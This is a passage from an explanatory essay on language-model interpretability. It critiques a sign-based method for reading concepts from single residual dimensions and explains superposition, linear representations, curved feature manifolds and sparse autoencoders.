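In another experiment, they corrupted the vector of a prompt's subject, such as the country in a question about a capital, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. At one early layer, they then restored the original signs of the vector's coordinates but kept the corrupted magnitudes. This recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the right answer's lost probability in eight models, while random signs recovered none.

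These are strong results for such a simple method. They show that the signs of a model's coordinates contain much of what the model represents, and that changing the signs changes the output. But they don't yet show that a single dimension represents anything, or that these particular axes matter.

### One dimension or several hundred

The best single dimension for a concept scores about 0.87 on average. If its errors are equally common among tokens that express the concept and tokens that don't, it has the concept's sign for 13% of the tokens that don't. In Qwen3.5-4B's vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, that is about 32,000 unrelated tokens. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes individual dimensions as "binary registers read one at a time".

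Detection becomes accurate only when it combines many dimensions. In the catalogs built without hand-picked tokens, the median pattern has between 18 and 181 dimensions, depending on the model and the layer. Changing the output takes more dimensions than detection does. The reversal experiments used a looser cut-off, 0.6 instead of 0.75, to include more dimensions, and the output changed only once roughly 200 to 500 were reversed.

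A dimension doesn't keep its role through the model, either, so a claim like "dimension 847 means animal" could hold at one layer at most. Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims*, which appears to be an earlier version of the work, compared the dimensions that belong to a concept at different layers. On average, only 4% of the dimensions used at either of two non-adjacent layers were used at both, about what chance would give.

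Detecting a concept and producing it also depend on different sets of dimensions. Forcing the signs of dimensions towards a concept did not make the model write about it. Nalagatla and colleagues then pushed the attention blocks' outputs towards the signs of the unembedding directions for the concept's words, and the model wrote fluently about the concept in 60% to 77% of trials. The dimensions that mattered most for this were almost unrelated to those that best detect the concept.

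A pattern of signs over many dimensions is itself a direction. In the invented example, the animal pattern corresponds to the vector (1, −1, 0, 1), and counting matches roughly measures how far a token's vector extends along it. Reversing signs changes how far the token's vector extends along the same direction. A token with the values (3, −1, 5, 2) has an inner product of 3 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 6 with the pattern. Reversing the signs on dimensions 1, 2 and 4 gives (−3, 1, 5, −2), and the inner product becomes −6. A researcher could get the same reduction without looking at single dimensions, by subtracting a multiple of the pattern's vector from the token's vector.

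Two further results in the paper are as consistent with concepts being directions as with concepts being single dimensions. A network that could combine dimensions in complicated ways detected concepts no better than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of all the coordinates. This suggests that concepts can be read along a direction, and a weighted sum works equally well in rotated coordinates. The regression's weights mostly had the same signs as the patterns, but we would expect this on any set of axes, since both signs depend on whether the concept's tokens have higher or lower values on each axis.

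### Signs along random axes

If the method worked better on the model's own axes than on random ones, that would be evidence that dimensions are better units of concepts than other directions. But there is a mathematical reason to suspect that random axes would work nearly as well.

Take two vectors at an angle θ and a random axis. The plane at right angles to the axis (a hyperplane, in higher dimensions) divides the space into a positive and a negative side. The two vectors have different signs on this axis only if the hyperplane passes between them. *Learning Hash Codes via Hamming Distance Targets* (2018) pictures one vector turning towards the other, with one sign changing at each hyperplane it crosses. Within the flat sheet that contains both vectors, the dividing line is equally likely to lie at any angle over a half-turn, and it separates the vectors for θ of those angles. So

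probability of different signs = θ / π

with θ in radians, or θ/180 in degrees. Identical vectors never differ in sign, vectors at 60 degrees differ on a third of random axes, and perpendicular vectors differ on half. *Circulant Binary Embedding* (2014) uses this to compress vectors, and shows that the estimate of the angle becomes more precise as the number of axes grows.

With thousands of axes, the number on which two vectors differ in sign gives a precise estimate of the angle between them. On 2,560 independent random axes, two vectors at 60 degrees would differ in sign on about 853, and two perpendicular vectors on about 1,280, with chance typically moving either count by only about 25. If the vectors for animals lie closer to one another than to other vectors, their signs will therefore agree more often on almost any set of axes.

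A similar calculation applies to the prediction experiment. Along random axes, a vector's coordinates look like draws from a bell curve. Replacing each coordinate with its sign then turns the vector by about 37 degrees, while shuffling the signs turns it by about 90, so it isn't surprising that the first change preserves many predictions and the second none.

One result does suggest that the model's own axes are unusual. Using the signs of only the 800 largest coordinates, and setting the others to zero, raised the top-five figure for Qwen3-32B from 55.5% to 75.5%. If the 5,120 coordinates had followed a bell curve, this would have turned the vector slightly further from the original (42 degrees instead of 37) and should have made predictions worse. The most likely explanation is that a minority of coordinates are much larger than they would be in a bell curve. But large coordinates can arise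 from the training algorithm without representing concepts.

The direct test would be to rotate the vectors at random and repeat the procedure. **Neither version of the paper includes a random-rotation control**, in the main text or the appendices. The reported controls compare the right signs with wrong ones, trained weights with random ones, or one list of tokens with another, always on the model's own axes.

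The closest test to a change of axes involved attention. Before an attention block compares or copies vectors, learned matrices convert them into new vectors, called keys and values, with new coordinates. The sign method also detected every concept above chance in these coordinates. Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that the matrices preserve a structure aligned with the axes, but the same result would follow if the method worked on almost any axes.

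Rotation could still make a difference, because the calculation concerns angles between whole vectors, while the scoring rule selects individual axes. If an axis is positive for exactly half of all other tokens, even a concept whose tokens are all positive on it scores only (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Nearly all the dimensions in a pattern must therefore have one sign more often than the other across the vocabulary, and a rotation could change how many dimensions do.

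Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, ran the rotation test on text embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to find similar documents. They compressed embeddings from the company Cohere to two bits per coordinate, with and without rotating them first. Rotation made the compressed distances follow the true distances more closely, raising the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.91. But it also made the nearest neighbour harder to identify, raising the error rate in comparisons between the true nearest neighbour and other candidates from 5.8% to 8.8%. When they kept only each coordinate's sign, rotation raised the error rate from 8.9% to 15.6%.

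So a trained network's original axes can be better than random ones for some purposes, even if both preserve angles. However, Xiao and Cao's embeddings are finished outputs, not residual streams, and the rotation had the opposite effect on a set of image descriptors. For the sign method, their result suggests that a rotation could leave the 175 concepts detectable but change the catalogs, which the researchers build from nearest neighbours.

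Nalagatla claims that the standard axes suffice for reading features, but explicitly not that they are the only or the best ones. The evidence supports this claim, but the claim is too weak to justify an inventory of concepts. If many sets of axes suffice, the method gives no reason to treat the dimensions as the model's own units.

### Concepts as lists of tokens

The sign method is also limited by the token vocabulary, because every concept in it starts as a list of tokens chosen by a person or a program. To build the automatic catalogs, Nalagatla and colleagues take one token, collect the 60 tokens with the most similar signs, and split this group along the dimensions where the tokens' signs differ. The token "France", for example, yields one cluster with "Paris" and "Parigi" and another with "Spain" and "Italy".

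This method separates different relations to one word. It produces between 37,327 and 682,323 concepts per catalog, and in Gemma 3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B there are more concepts than tokens. But the totals depend on how much two clusters must overlap to count as duplicates, and the researchers don't present them as the number of concepts in the model.

A typical cluster has about 20 tokens. A concept such as "the loop variable in a loop that counts down" has no such list of tokens, because the same variable name can occur in any loop. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with whole documents. Their catalog has no entry for "sports article", so one has to add up many entries for individual words.

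The method also detects the 175 concepts almost perfectly in the embedding matrix, before the model has done any processing. Much of what it finds may therefore be similarity between words, which the matrix has to encode anyway. The tests on words with two meanings are more informative about the model's processing, and their results are good but far from perfect.

### Why neurons are different

An MLP neuron is a better candidate for a unit of concepts than a single residual dimension, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron contributes only when its input is positive. Nothing comparable happens when the value of a residual dimension crosses zero.

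In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of these signs in image classifiers. Reversing the signs of 20% of the neurons in every hidden layer reduced accuracy to around 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. In a second experiment, they replaced the size of every activation with a random number but kept its sign. A ResNet still classified 93% to 95% of images correctly. Simpler networks lost 32 to 36 percentage points of accuracy with three of the four nonlinearities tested, and about 2 with the fourth.

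In the second experiment, the researchers enforced the correct signs at every layer to isolate the information in the sizes. Errors in the first experiment could build up from layer to layer, so the comparison somewhat favours signs. Still, the results show that which neurons are positive can matter more than how strongly they respond. These results concern the pattern over a whole network and do not give any one neuron a meaning.

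If special axes were enough to put one concept on each axis, the sign method should work much better on neurons than on residual dimensions. Nalagatla and colleagues ran the same procedure on both:

| Average score of the best single unit | MLP neurons | Residual dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.819 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.818 | 0.773 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.861 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.787 | 0.792 |

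(The residual scores are all lower here than in the earlier table, probably because the procedure differed slightly.)

Neurons did a little better in three models, but they outnumber the residual dimensions by 3.5 to 5 times, which makes a high top score more likely. The small gap could mean that residual axes are nearly as special as neuron axes, or that the method doesn't depend much on special axes. The second explanation fits the calculation about angles. Randomly rotating both sets of vectors would help decide between the two.

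### Neurons with several meanings

People tried to interpret single neurons long before this. Nalagatla traces the debate through research on image networks. In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested which units matched a concept by comparing where each unit responded in an image with regions that people had labelled. In the same year, Olah and colleagues found that single units were interpretable more often than random directions, but reported that the question was contested. In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi found that representing a concept usually takes several units.

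Concepts are hard to read from single neurons partly because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described an image classifier neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

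It is hard to see what property Korean text shares with citations but not with most other text, though the neuron may respond to a single concept that people haven't thought of. Calling it a "citation neuron" would also be misleading, since switching it off to study citations would disturb the model's handling of Korean too.

A polysemantic neuron can still be useful to the model when combined with others. Suppose one neuron responds to citations and Korean text, and another responds to Korean text and recipes. Neither neuron identifies Korean on its own, but a later layer can detect it by responding only when both are active. The concept then corresponds to a combination of neurons, much as the animal pattern is a combination of dimensions.

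Researchers haven't settled how much single neurons can explain. Nalagatla suggests that polysemantic units may occur mainly in MLP blocks, and that residual dimensions are more specific. The comparison above doesn't support this, since the best neurons were about as specific as the best dimensions. Other researchers have returned to studying neurons as parts of circuits, the chains of components that produce a particular output. A neuron can matter in a circuit without having a single meaning. The model's computation does single out neuron axes from other directions, but in the documented cases unrelated concepts still shared an axis.

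## Features as directions, and the argument from superposition

Concepts that share a neuron can still have separate directions, just as "dogs" and "jump" had separate arrows even though both had values on both dimensions. Most researchers take features, the third candidate, to be such directions. A model has a fixed set of tokens and dimensions, but any space with two or more dimensions has infinitely many directions. Anyone arguing for features therefore has to explain which directions represent concepts and why a model would use them.

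### What counts as a feature

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) discuss three definitions of a feature and find problems with all of them. One definition is any function of the input, meaning any number computed from the text. "Cat plus car", a number that rises with either, would then be as good a feature as "cat", though it looks more like a mixture of two. Another definition, which is roughly how Ferrando and colleagues use the word, is a property that people understand. This would exclude anything a model discovers before people do, such as an unknown chemical structure that helps a network predict how proteins fold.

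Elhage and colleagues, with reservations, define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They call this definition slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because for most proposed features nobody has seen a network large enough to test whether they would get their own neuron.

All three definitions describe properties of the input. Researchers also use "feature" for the direction along which a model represents such a property, and for a variable the model computes with. The property, the direction and the variable can differ. For example, "this line has 42 characters" is a property of a text, but a model might represent it with several directions, and the variable its next step uses might be the number of characters left in the line. An inventory of concepts should list the variables the model computes with, so the important question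 is whether each variable has a direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that they do is the *linear representation hypothesis*. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the field's methods, describes it as one of two theories behind most work with sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues divide it into two parts. A model's vectors must break down into features that one can understand separately, and each feature must have a direction:

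h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here h is the model's vector, W₁ is the direction of feature 1, and x₁ is how strongly feature 1 is active. The vector for "dogs jump" was a sum of this kind. A feature's strength may depend on the text in complicated ways, because only the step from the features to the vector has to be linear.

There are some general reasons to expect this. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if the feature has a direction. A network could also store concepts in other ways. For two numbers x and y between 0 and 1, Elhage and colleagues give the code

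t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. The first decimal place gives x to within a tenth, and the remaining digits give y, so one number stores two concepts and neither has its own direction. Decoding t requires sharp jumps that a network can only approximate, using many neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore doubt that models use such codes much, but they list this among their open questions.

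*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a different explanation, proving that in a simplified model of text with hidden concepts, learning to predict the next token leads to linear representations, whatever the architecture. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a theorem that supports a similar conclusion. Under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property of this kind, so does every model that gives the same output probabilities.

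The best-known evidence predates large language models and comes from the word vectors that Mikolov and colleagues studied in 2013, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". *Beyond the Black Box* reviews two findings from 2023 about language models. Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of places and dates, and Marks and Tegmark found a direction that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. These results mostly show that a concept is readable along a direction. A concept can be readable without being a unit, as "blue square" was in the imaginary model of colours and shapes.

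"Linear" also has several meanings. The speaker in the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* counts at least three in the literature. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) lists the three that Kiho Park and others connected in a formal account:

- In the subspace sense, pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ along the same direction.
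- In the probing sense, a weighted sum of the coordinates predicts the concept.
- In the intervention sense, adding a vector makes the model express the concept. Part of Park's definition, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, is that adding the vector raises the concept's probability.

Connecting these senses requires deciding how to measure angles. A model scores a token by the inner product of its final vector with the token's output vector. Suppose the final vector is (2, 1) and two tokens have the output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The scores are 3 and 1. If the first coordinate is halved in the final vector and doubled in the output vectors, the final vector becomes (1, 1) and the output vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1). The scores are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the output vectors has risen from 0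 to 0.6.

Predictions alone therefore don't determine which concepts are perpendicular. Park and others propose a different measure of angle, the causal inner product, which puts the final vectors and the output vectors into a common space. A trained model's residual stream has definite angles, because its normalization allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve angles. But the training objective doesn't require those angles to match relations between concepts.

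*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that disagree about which representations count as the same. This matters for superposition because "nearly perpendicular" has a definite meaning only if stretching the space counts as changing the representation.

### From a shortage of dimensions to directions

If concepts are directions, a model does not have to give each one an axis. This allows the following argument:

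1. A model represents each concept by a direction.
2. It can use more concepts than it has dimensions.
3. Only a few of them are active at any one point in a text.
4. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions.

Under the superposition hypothesis, a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions, and will predict text better if it does. If so, the dimensions are not its units of concepts, and it can have more units than dimensions.

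In support of the second premise, Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with very little public presence, and presumably about more such people than the models have neurons. The same example supports the third premise, because such a person's name makes up far less than one in a million tokens. The J-lens results also fit the third premise, since a typical combination has about 25 vectors, though these account for only a small part of the activation.

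The fourth premise is mathematical. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in d dimensions, the cosine is a sum of d small products, about half of them positive and half negative. These mostly cancel, so its typical size is about 1/√d. In the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3.5-9B, that is about 1/64, or 0.016.

Large cosines are very rare. The chance that a random pair has a cosine larger than ε in size is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). A list of N directions has about N²/2 pairs, so we should expect at most about N²·exp(−dε²/2) pairs to overlap by more than ε. If this number is below 1, at least one list of N directions has no such pair. That holds for any N up to about

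N = exp(dε²/4)

With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.2, the exponent is 40.96 and N is about 6 × 10¹⁷.

| Largest overlap allowed (ε) | Directions guaranteed in 768 dimensions | Directions guaranteed in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,200 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 10⁴⁰ |

These numbers are minimums, and some are very low. For example, 768 directions fit in 768 dimensions with no overlap, but the formula gives a minimum of only 7 when an overlap of 0.1 is allowed. The numbers in the table also depend heavily on how much overlap a model can tolerate.

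### What the overlap costs

Suppose k features are active, each with strength 1, along random directions. A later layer reads one of them by taking the inner product of the vector with that feature's direction. The result is the feature's own strength plus the sum of its cosines with the other active features. This sum is noise with a typical size of about √(k/d).

For example, suppose a million features share 4,096 dimensions, and a feature counts as active if its reading is above 0.5. With 25 active features, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.08, and an absent feature almost never reaches 0.5. With 100, the standard deviation is about 0.16, so the threshold is only 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Normally distributed noise exceeds that about 0.07% of the time, so roughly 700 absent features would appear active, seven times the number that are actually active.

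Low overlap between each pair of features is therefore not enough. If five active features each have a cosine of 0.2 with a sixth, the reading for the sixth is 1 even if that feature is absent.

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a more general limit. Recovering n features, of which at most k are active at once, requires a number of dimensions at least proportional to k·log(n/k). If k stays fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that this holds even if the model must read its features linearly, though nonlinear reading allows more features.

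But the number of active features may not stay the same as the list of features grows. Elhage and colleagues assume instead that each feature is active with a fixed probability p, so a longer list means more active features. The limit is then proportional to the number of dimensions, at about 1/(p·log(1/p)) features per dimension, times an unspecified constant. For features that are active once in a thousand tokens, this is about 145 per dimension before applying the constant. The figure of 6 × 10¹⁷ counts the directions that fit, which may be far more than the number of concepts a model could use.

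### Toy models of superposition

To find out whether a network would accept these costs, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on invented features. Each feature is 0 with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list of features, x, by a matrix W to get a shorter vector, then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

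ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b is a learned constant for each feature. Training penalises the squared error in each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. Without the ReLU, the network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, so it stores the most important ones and leaves out the rest.

With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. In one experiment, the network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it gave one dimension to each of the two most important features. At a sparsity of 80%, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

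The pentagon shows how a network can read overlapping features. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, the two negative readings disappear in the ReLU. A negative b of the right size removes the positive readings for the two neighbours, and slightly longer vectors make up for what feature 1 loses. An idealised pentagon of this kind (squared length 1.45, b = −0.45) gives these readings:

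| Features active at strength 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network outputs neither of them and instead outputs feature 2, whose direction lies between theirs. Storing all five features is still worthwhile if this rarely happens.

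Changes between these arrangements tend to be abrupt. With two features and one dimension, the network either ignores one feature or stores the two in opposite directions, and the best choice switches suddenly as sparsity or importance changes. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found a similar all-or-nothing pattern with 1,000 features, where nearly every feature's vector had a length close to 0 or 1. More frequent features were more likely to be represented. Changing the weight decay also changed how much superposition occurred.

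The features so far were independent. The networks tended to make features perpendicular when they always occurred together, and to put them in opposite directions when they never did. But if two features always occur together and there is only room for one, the network stores their sum and drops their difference, so it has one direction for two of the features that the researchers had defined. This makes it hard to recover a list of concepts from a model's directions, because a direction may stand for a combination that is common in the training data.

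Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition. They had 40 neurons calculate the absolute values of 100 features. When features were often active, each neuron served a single feature. As features became active less often, more neurons served several, and the network still approximated many of the answers. Polysemantic neurons can therefore arise simply because they are useful for the task.

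Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced some of these results. The Redwood researchers also found that the boundaries between arrangements depend heavily on the choice of nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real networks, but are much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes will.

### Evidence from real models

Researchers know the features in a toy model because they chose them. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so the evidence for superposition there is indirect.

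Elhage and colleagues rely mainly on polysemantic neurons as evidence for superposition. Their theory predicts more of these neurons where features are rarer, and in the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons increases in later layers, which detect rarer things. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are also extremely polysemantic. This layer may partly serve to distinguish uses of the same token, such as "die" in English and in German, and each use is rare.

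But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. A network with 768 features along 768 perpendicular directions has no superposition, but every neuron will respond to many features if those directions are tilted relative to the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues make this point themselves and ask whether there is a statistical test for superposition.

The unembedding is more direct evidence, since it has far more output directions than the model has dimensions. But these directions represent tokens, and the scores of similar tokens could rise and fall together. The argument from obscure people still seems good to me, but it supports the second premise, not the first. A model could know about more people than it has dimensions without giving each person a direction.

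If superposition is common, it also makes models harder to study. When directions overlap, a weight that connects two features may exist only because of the overlap, so a researcher who found all the right directions could still be misled about how the model uses them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than on a single prompt.

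### Days of the week

The first premise has more specific counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on a circle in calendar order.

A circle takes up two dimensions, but under a definition by Engels and colleagues it is one feature rather than two. They call a group of dimensions reducible if it separates into parts that vary independently, or if it is a mixture of features that occur at different times. Colour and shape are separable because a square can be any colour. The coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because knowing the horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions.

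Circles would be useful for problems such as "two days after Monday", because adding two days means moving two sevenths of the way around the circle. Engels and colleagues moved the vectors of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B around the circle, and the models' answers changed as predicted. They conclude in their abstract that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

A defender of directions could answer that each day still has its own direction. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle, projecting onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days. The directions overlap a lot, but this does little harm because a text usually mentions one day at a time.

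Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* objects that a list of seven directions, one for each day of the week, omits the information in their arrangement. The days lie in a plane in calendar order. If they were unrelated features that the model had packed into that plane, any order would work, and Monday might lie next to Thursday.

Whether the model uses the circle as a circle is less certain. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B responds to vectors between the days. They averaged the vectors for each day, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the vector at the weekday's token around this curve in equal steps. When they did this in layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and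 outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

The points between days on the circle could still mean something, such as a time of day. Engels and colleagues reported that phrases like "early morning" shift a day's vector towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance away from the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

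When a sentence was uncertain about the day of a flight ("usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the vector moved inwards along the line from one day's point to the centre, rather than around the curve towards the other day. When the sentence made the two days equally likely, the vector was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain.

In natural text, the vectors for a single day of the week looked widely scattered at first. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web excerpts that end in a day of the week and made seven versions of each, one for every day. They then subtracted the average vector of the seven versions from each version's vector. This left seven distinct clusters, so the context had mostly shifted the vectors for all seven days in the same way.

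These results support directions as the unit more than they support the circle. A spoke is a direction, and the distance along it seems to show how strongly the text indicates that day. The evidence from sensitivity is weaker than the rest because part of the pattern comes from the scores of the weekday tokens. Gupta and colleagues also say it is unclear whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the vectors a model normally produces.

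The circle may still matter for arithmetic, because Engels and colleagues found that changing it changed the answers. But Gupta and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which Llama solved problems about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition, and they suggest that circular arrangements can arise from patterns in the training data alone.

### Counting characters on a curve

It isn't surprising that a model treats the days of the week separately, because there are only seven. The number of characters in a line is a better test, because it has many values and neighbouring ones are similar. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to track the line's current length, estimate the remaining room, and compare it with the length of the next word.

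The model's average vectors for each character count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. Replacing only the part of the vector in those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. A linear probe after the first layers also predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), which on its own would suggest that the count has a direction, with longer lines further along it.

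A curve in six dimensions can represent 150 counts with vectors of similar length and still separate counts that are far apart. Along a single direction, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1 to keep the counts distinguishable. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

The other problem is that numbers on a straight line are hard to compare. Attention compares two vectors by a kind of inner product, which for such numbers amounts to multiplying them. A line of text with 42 characters and a limit of 50 gives 2,100, and so does one with 21 characters and a limit of 100, although the first is nearly full and the second mostly empty. If the counts and limits lie on curves instead, the model can rotate one curve onto the other, and the inner product is then highest when the two numbers match.

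Some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that it lines up with the curve for the line's width, with a small offset. The best-matching vectors for the two quantities have a cosine of only about 0.25 in the residual stream, but close to 1 after the head's matrices transform them. Each head therefore responds most when a certain number of characters remain, and several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of how many remain.

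### Is the unit the curve or the directions along it?

Gurnee and colleagues also describe the same curve as a set of directions. In a learned dictionary of ten million latents, built with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found ten that track the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, the next between about 45 and 65, and so on. Usually two are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate the count. Sums of the ten directions follow the curve closely, with slight kinks.

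Some representations are curved, and the standard reply is that enough directions can tile any curve. This is a good reply to the claim that directions cannot describe a model's count of the characters in a line. The count has no direction of its own, but narrower features such as "the line has 35 to 55 characters" do. However, Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers to be the features. If researchers may always replace a concept that has no direction with several narrower ones that do, almost nothing could count against the linear representation hypothesis.

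A better way to save the first premise is to weaken it. Gurnee and colleagues note that any feature can vary in strength, so an ordinary feature is a ray from the origin, and a curved feature is the set of all rays from the origin that pass through the curve. Both kinds can be scaled and added to other features. The character count therefore conflicts only with the claim that each concept has exactly one direction. Superposition is still possible because curved features can overlap too, but the number of directions would no longer equal the number of concepts.

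Two good reasons support treating the curve as the unit in this case. First, the model needs the count itself, but each of the ten latents only indicates whether the count falls within a range, such as 35 to 55. Second, the model's operation applies to the whole curve. The model compares every count with every width using one rotation, whereas a description in latents needs a separate connection for each pair of ranges. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complexity a "complexity tax".

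The days of the week failed the test of whether values between the points mean anything, but the character count seems more likely to pass it. Probes for the count are typically off by about five characters, so the model apparently blurs neighbouring counts together. A position between 42 and 44 is a sensible value, while a position between Monday and Tuesday does not seem to be one. A model may therefore have some units with meaningful values between the points and others without, and the shape its vectors form does not show which kind a concept has.

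Finding curves is harder than finding directions. Gurnee and colleagues could draw this curve because they already knew to plot the character count. They had first studied the task with probes alone and made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They learned which quantities to look for from the latents. Even where a curve is the better final description, a list of directions may be the only practical way to discover it.

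## How sparse autoencoders produce a list of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its list of directions from a model's vectors, so nobody has to name the concepts in advance. Researchers choose one site in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. They run the model on a large amount of text, save the vector at that site for each token, and train the SAE on these vectors while leaving the model unchanged.

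In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They ran the transformer on 40 million passages and saved the neurons' activations at 250 tokens in each, which gave them ten billion vectors. They trained their SAEs on about eight billion of these.

### Encoding and decoding

An SAE first computes a strength for every latent, then adds up the latents' directions in proportion to their strengths:

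- Encode: f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)
- Decode: x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the model's vector and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each row of the matrix W_enc is the direction along which the SAE reads one latent, and d₁ is the direction that latent 1 contributes to the reconstruction. The numbers in b_enc act as thresholds, and b_dec is a fixed vector that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

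loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, called the L1 penalty, favours sums with few active latents, and λ sets its weight. As with the J-lens vectors, many different sums can give the same vector, so the SAE needs a criterion for choosing among them. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a sparse sum may recover the directions from which the model built the vector, but an SAE will find sparse sums even if the hypothesis is wrong.

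Bricken and colleagues avoided more powerful algorithms for this problem partly because those algorithms might recover information that the model cannot access. An SAE's encoder is much like the first half of an MLP block, so a later layer could plausibly extract the same latents.

### A small vector in a toy SAE

Suppose an SAE for two-dimensional vectors has three latents, for dogs, jumping and taxes. Both b_enc and b_dec are zero, and the model's vector is (2.6, 0.8).

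| Latent | Read along | Result | Strength after ReLU | Direction added | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, −0.75) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Jumping | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Taxes | (−1, 0.75) | −2 | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (2.6, 0.8), so the reconstruction is exact, with two of the three latents active.

The SAE reads "dogs" along a different direction from the one it adds. The reading direction is at right angles to "jumping", so "jumping" doesn't affect the reading, as in the "dogs jump" example. Trained SAEs make similar adjustments. Bricken and colleagues found that when several latents have similar directions, their reading directions tilt away from one another. Neel Nanda replicated the main results on another one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the direction a latent reads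 and the one it adds.

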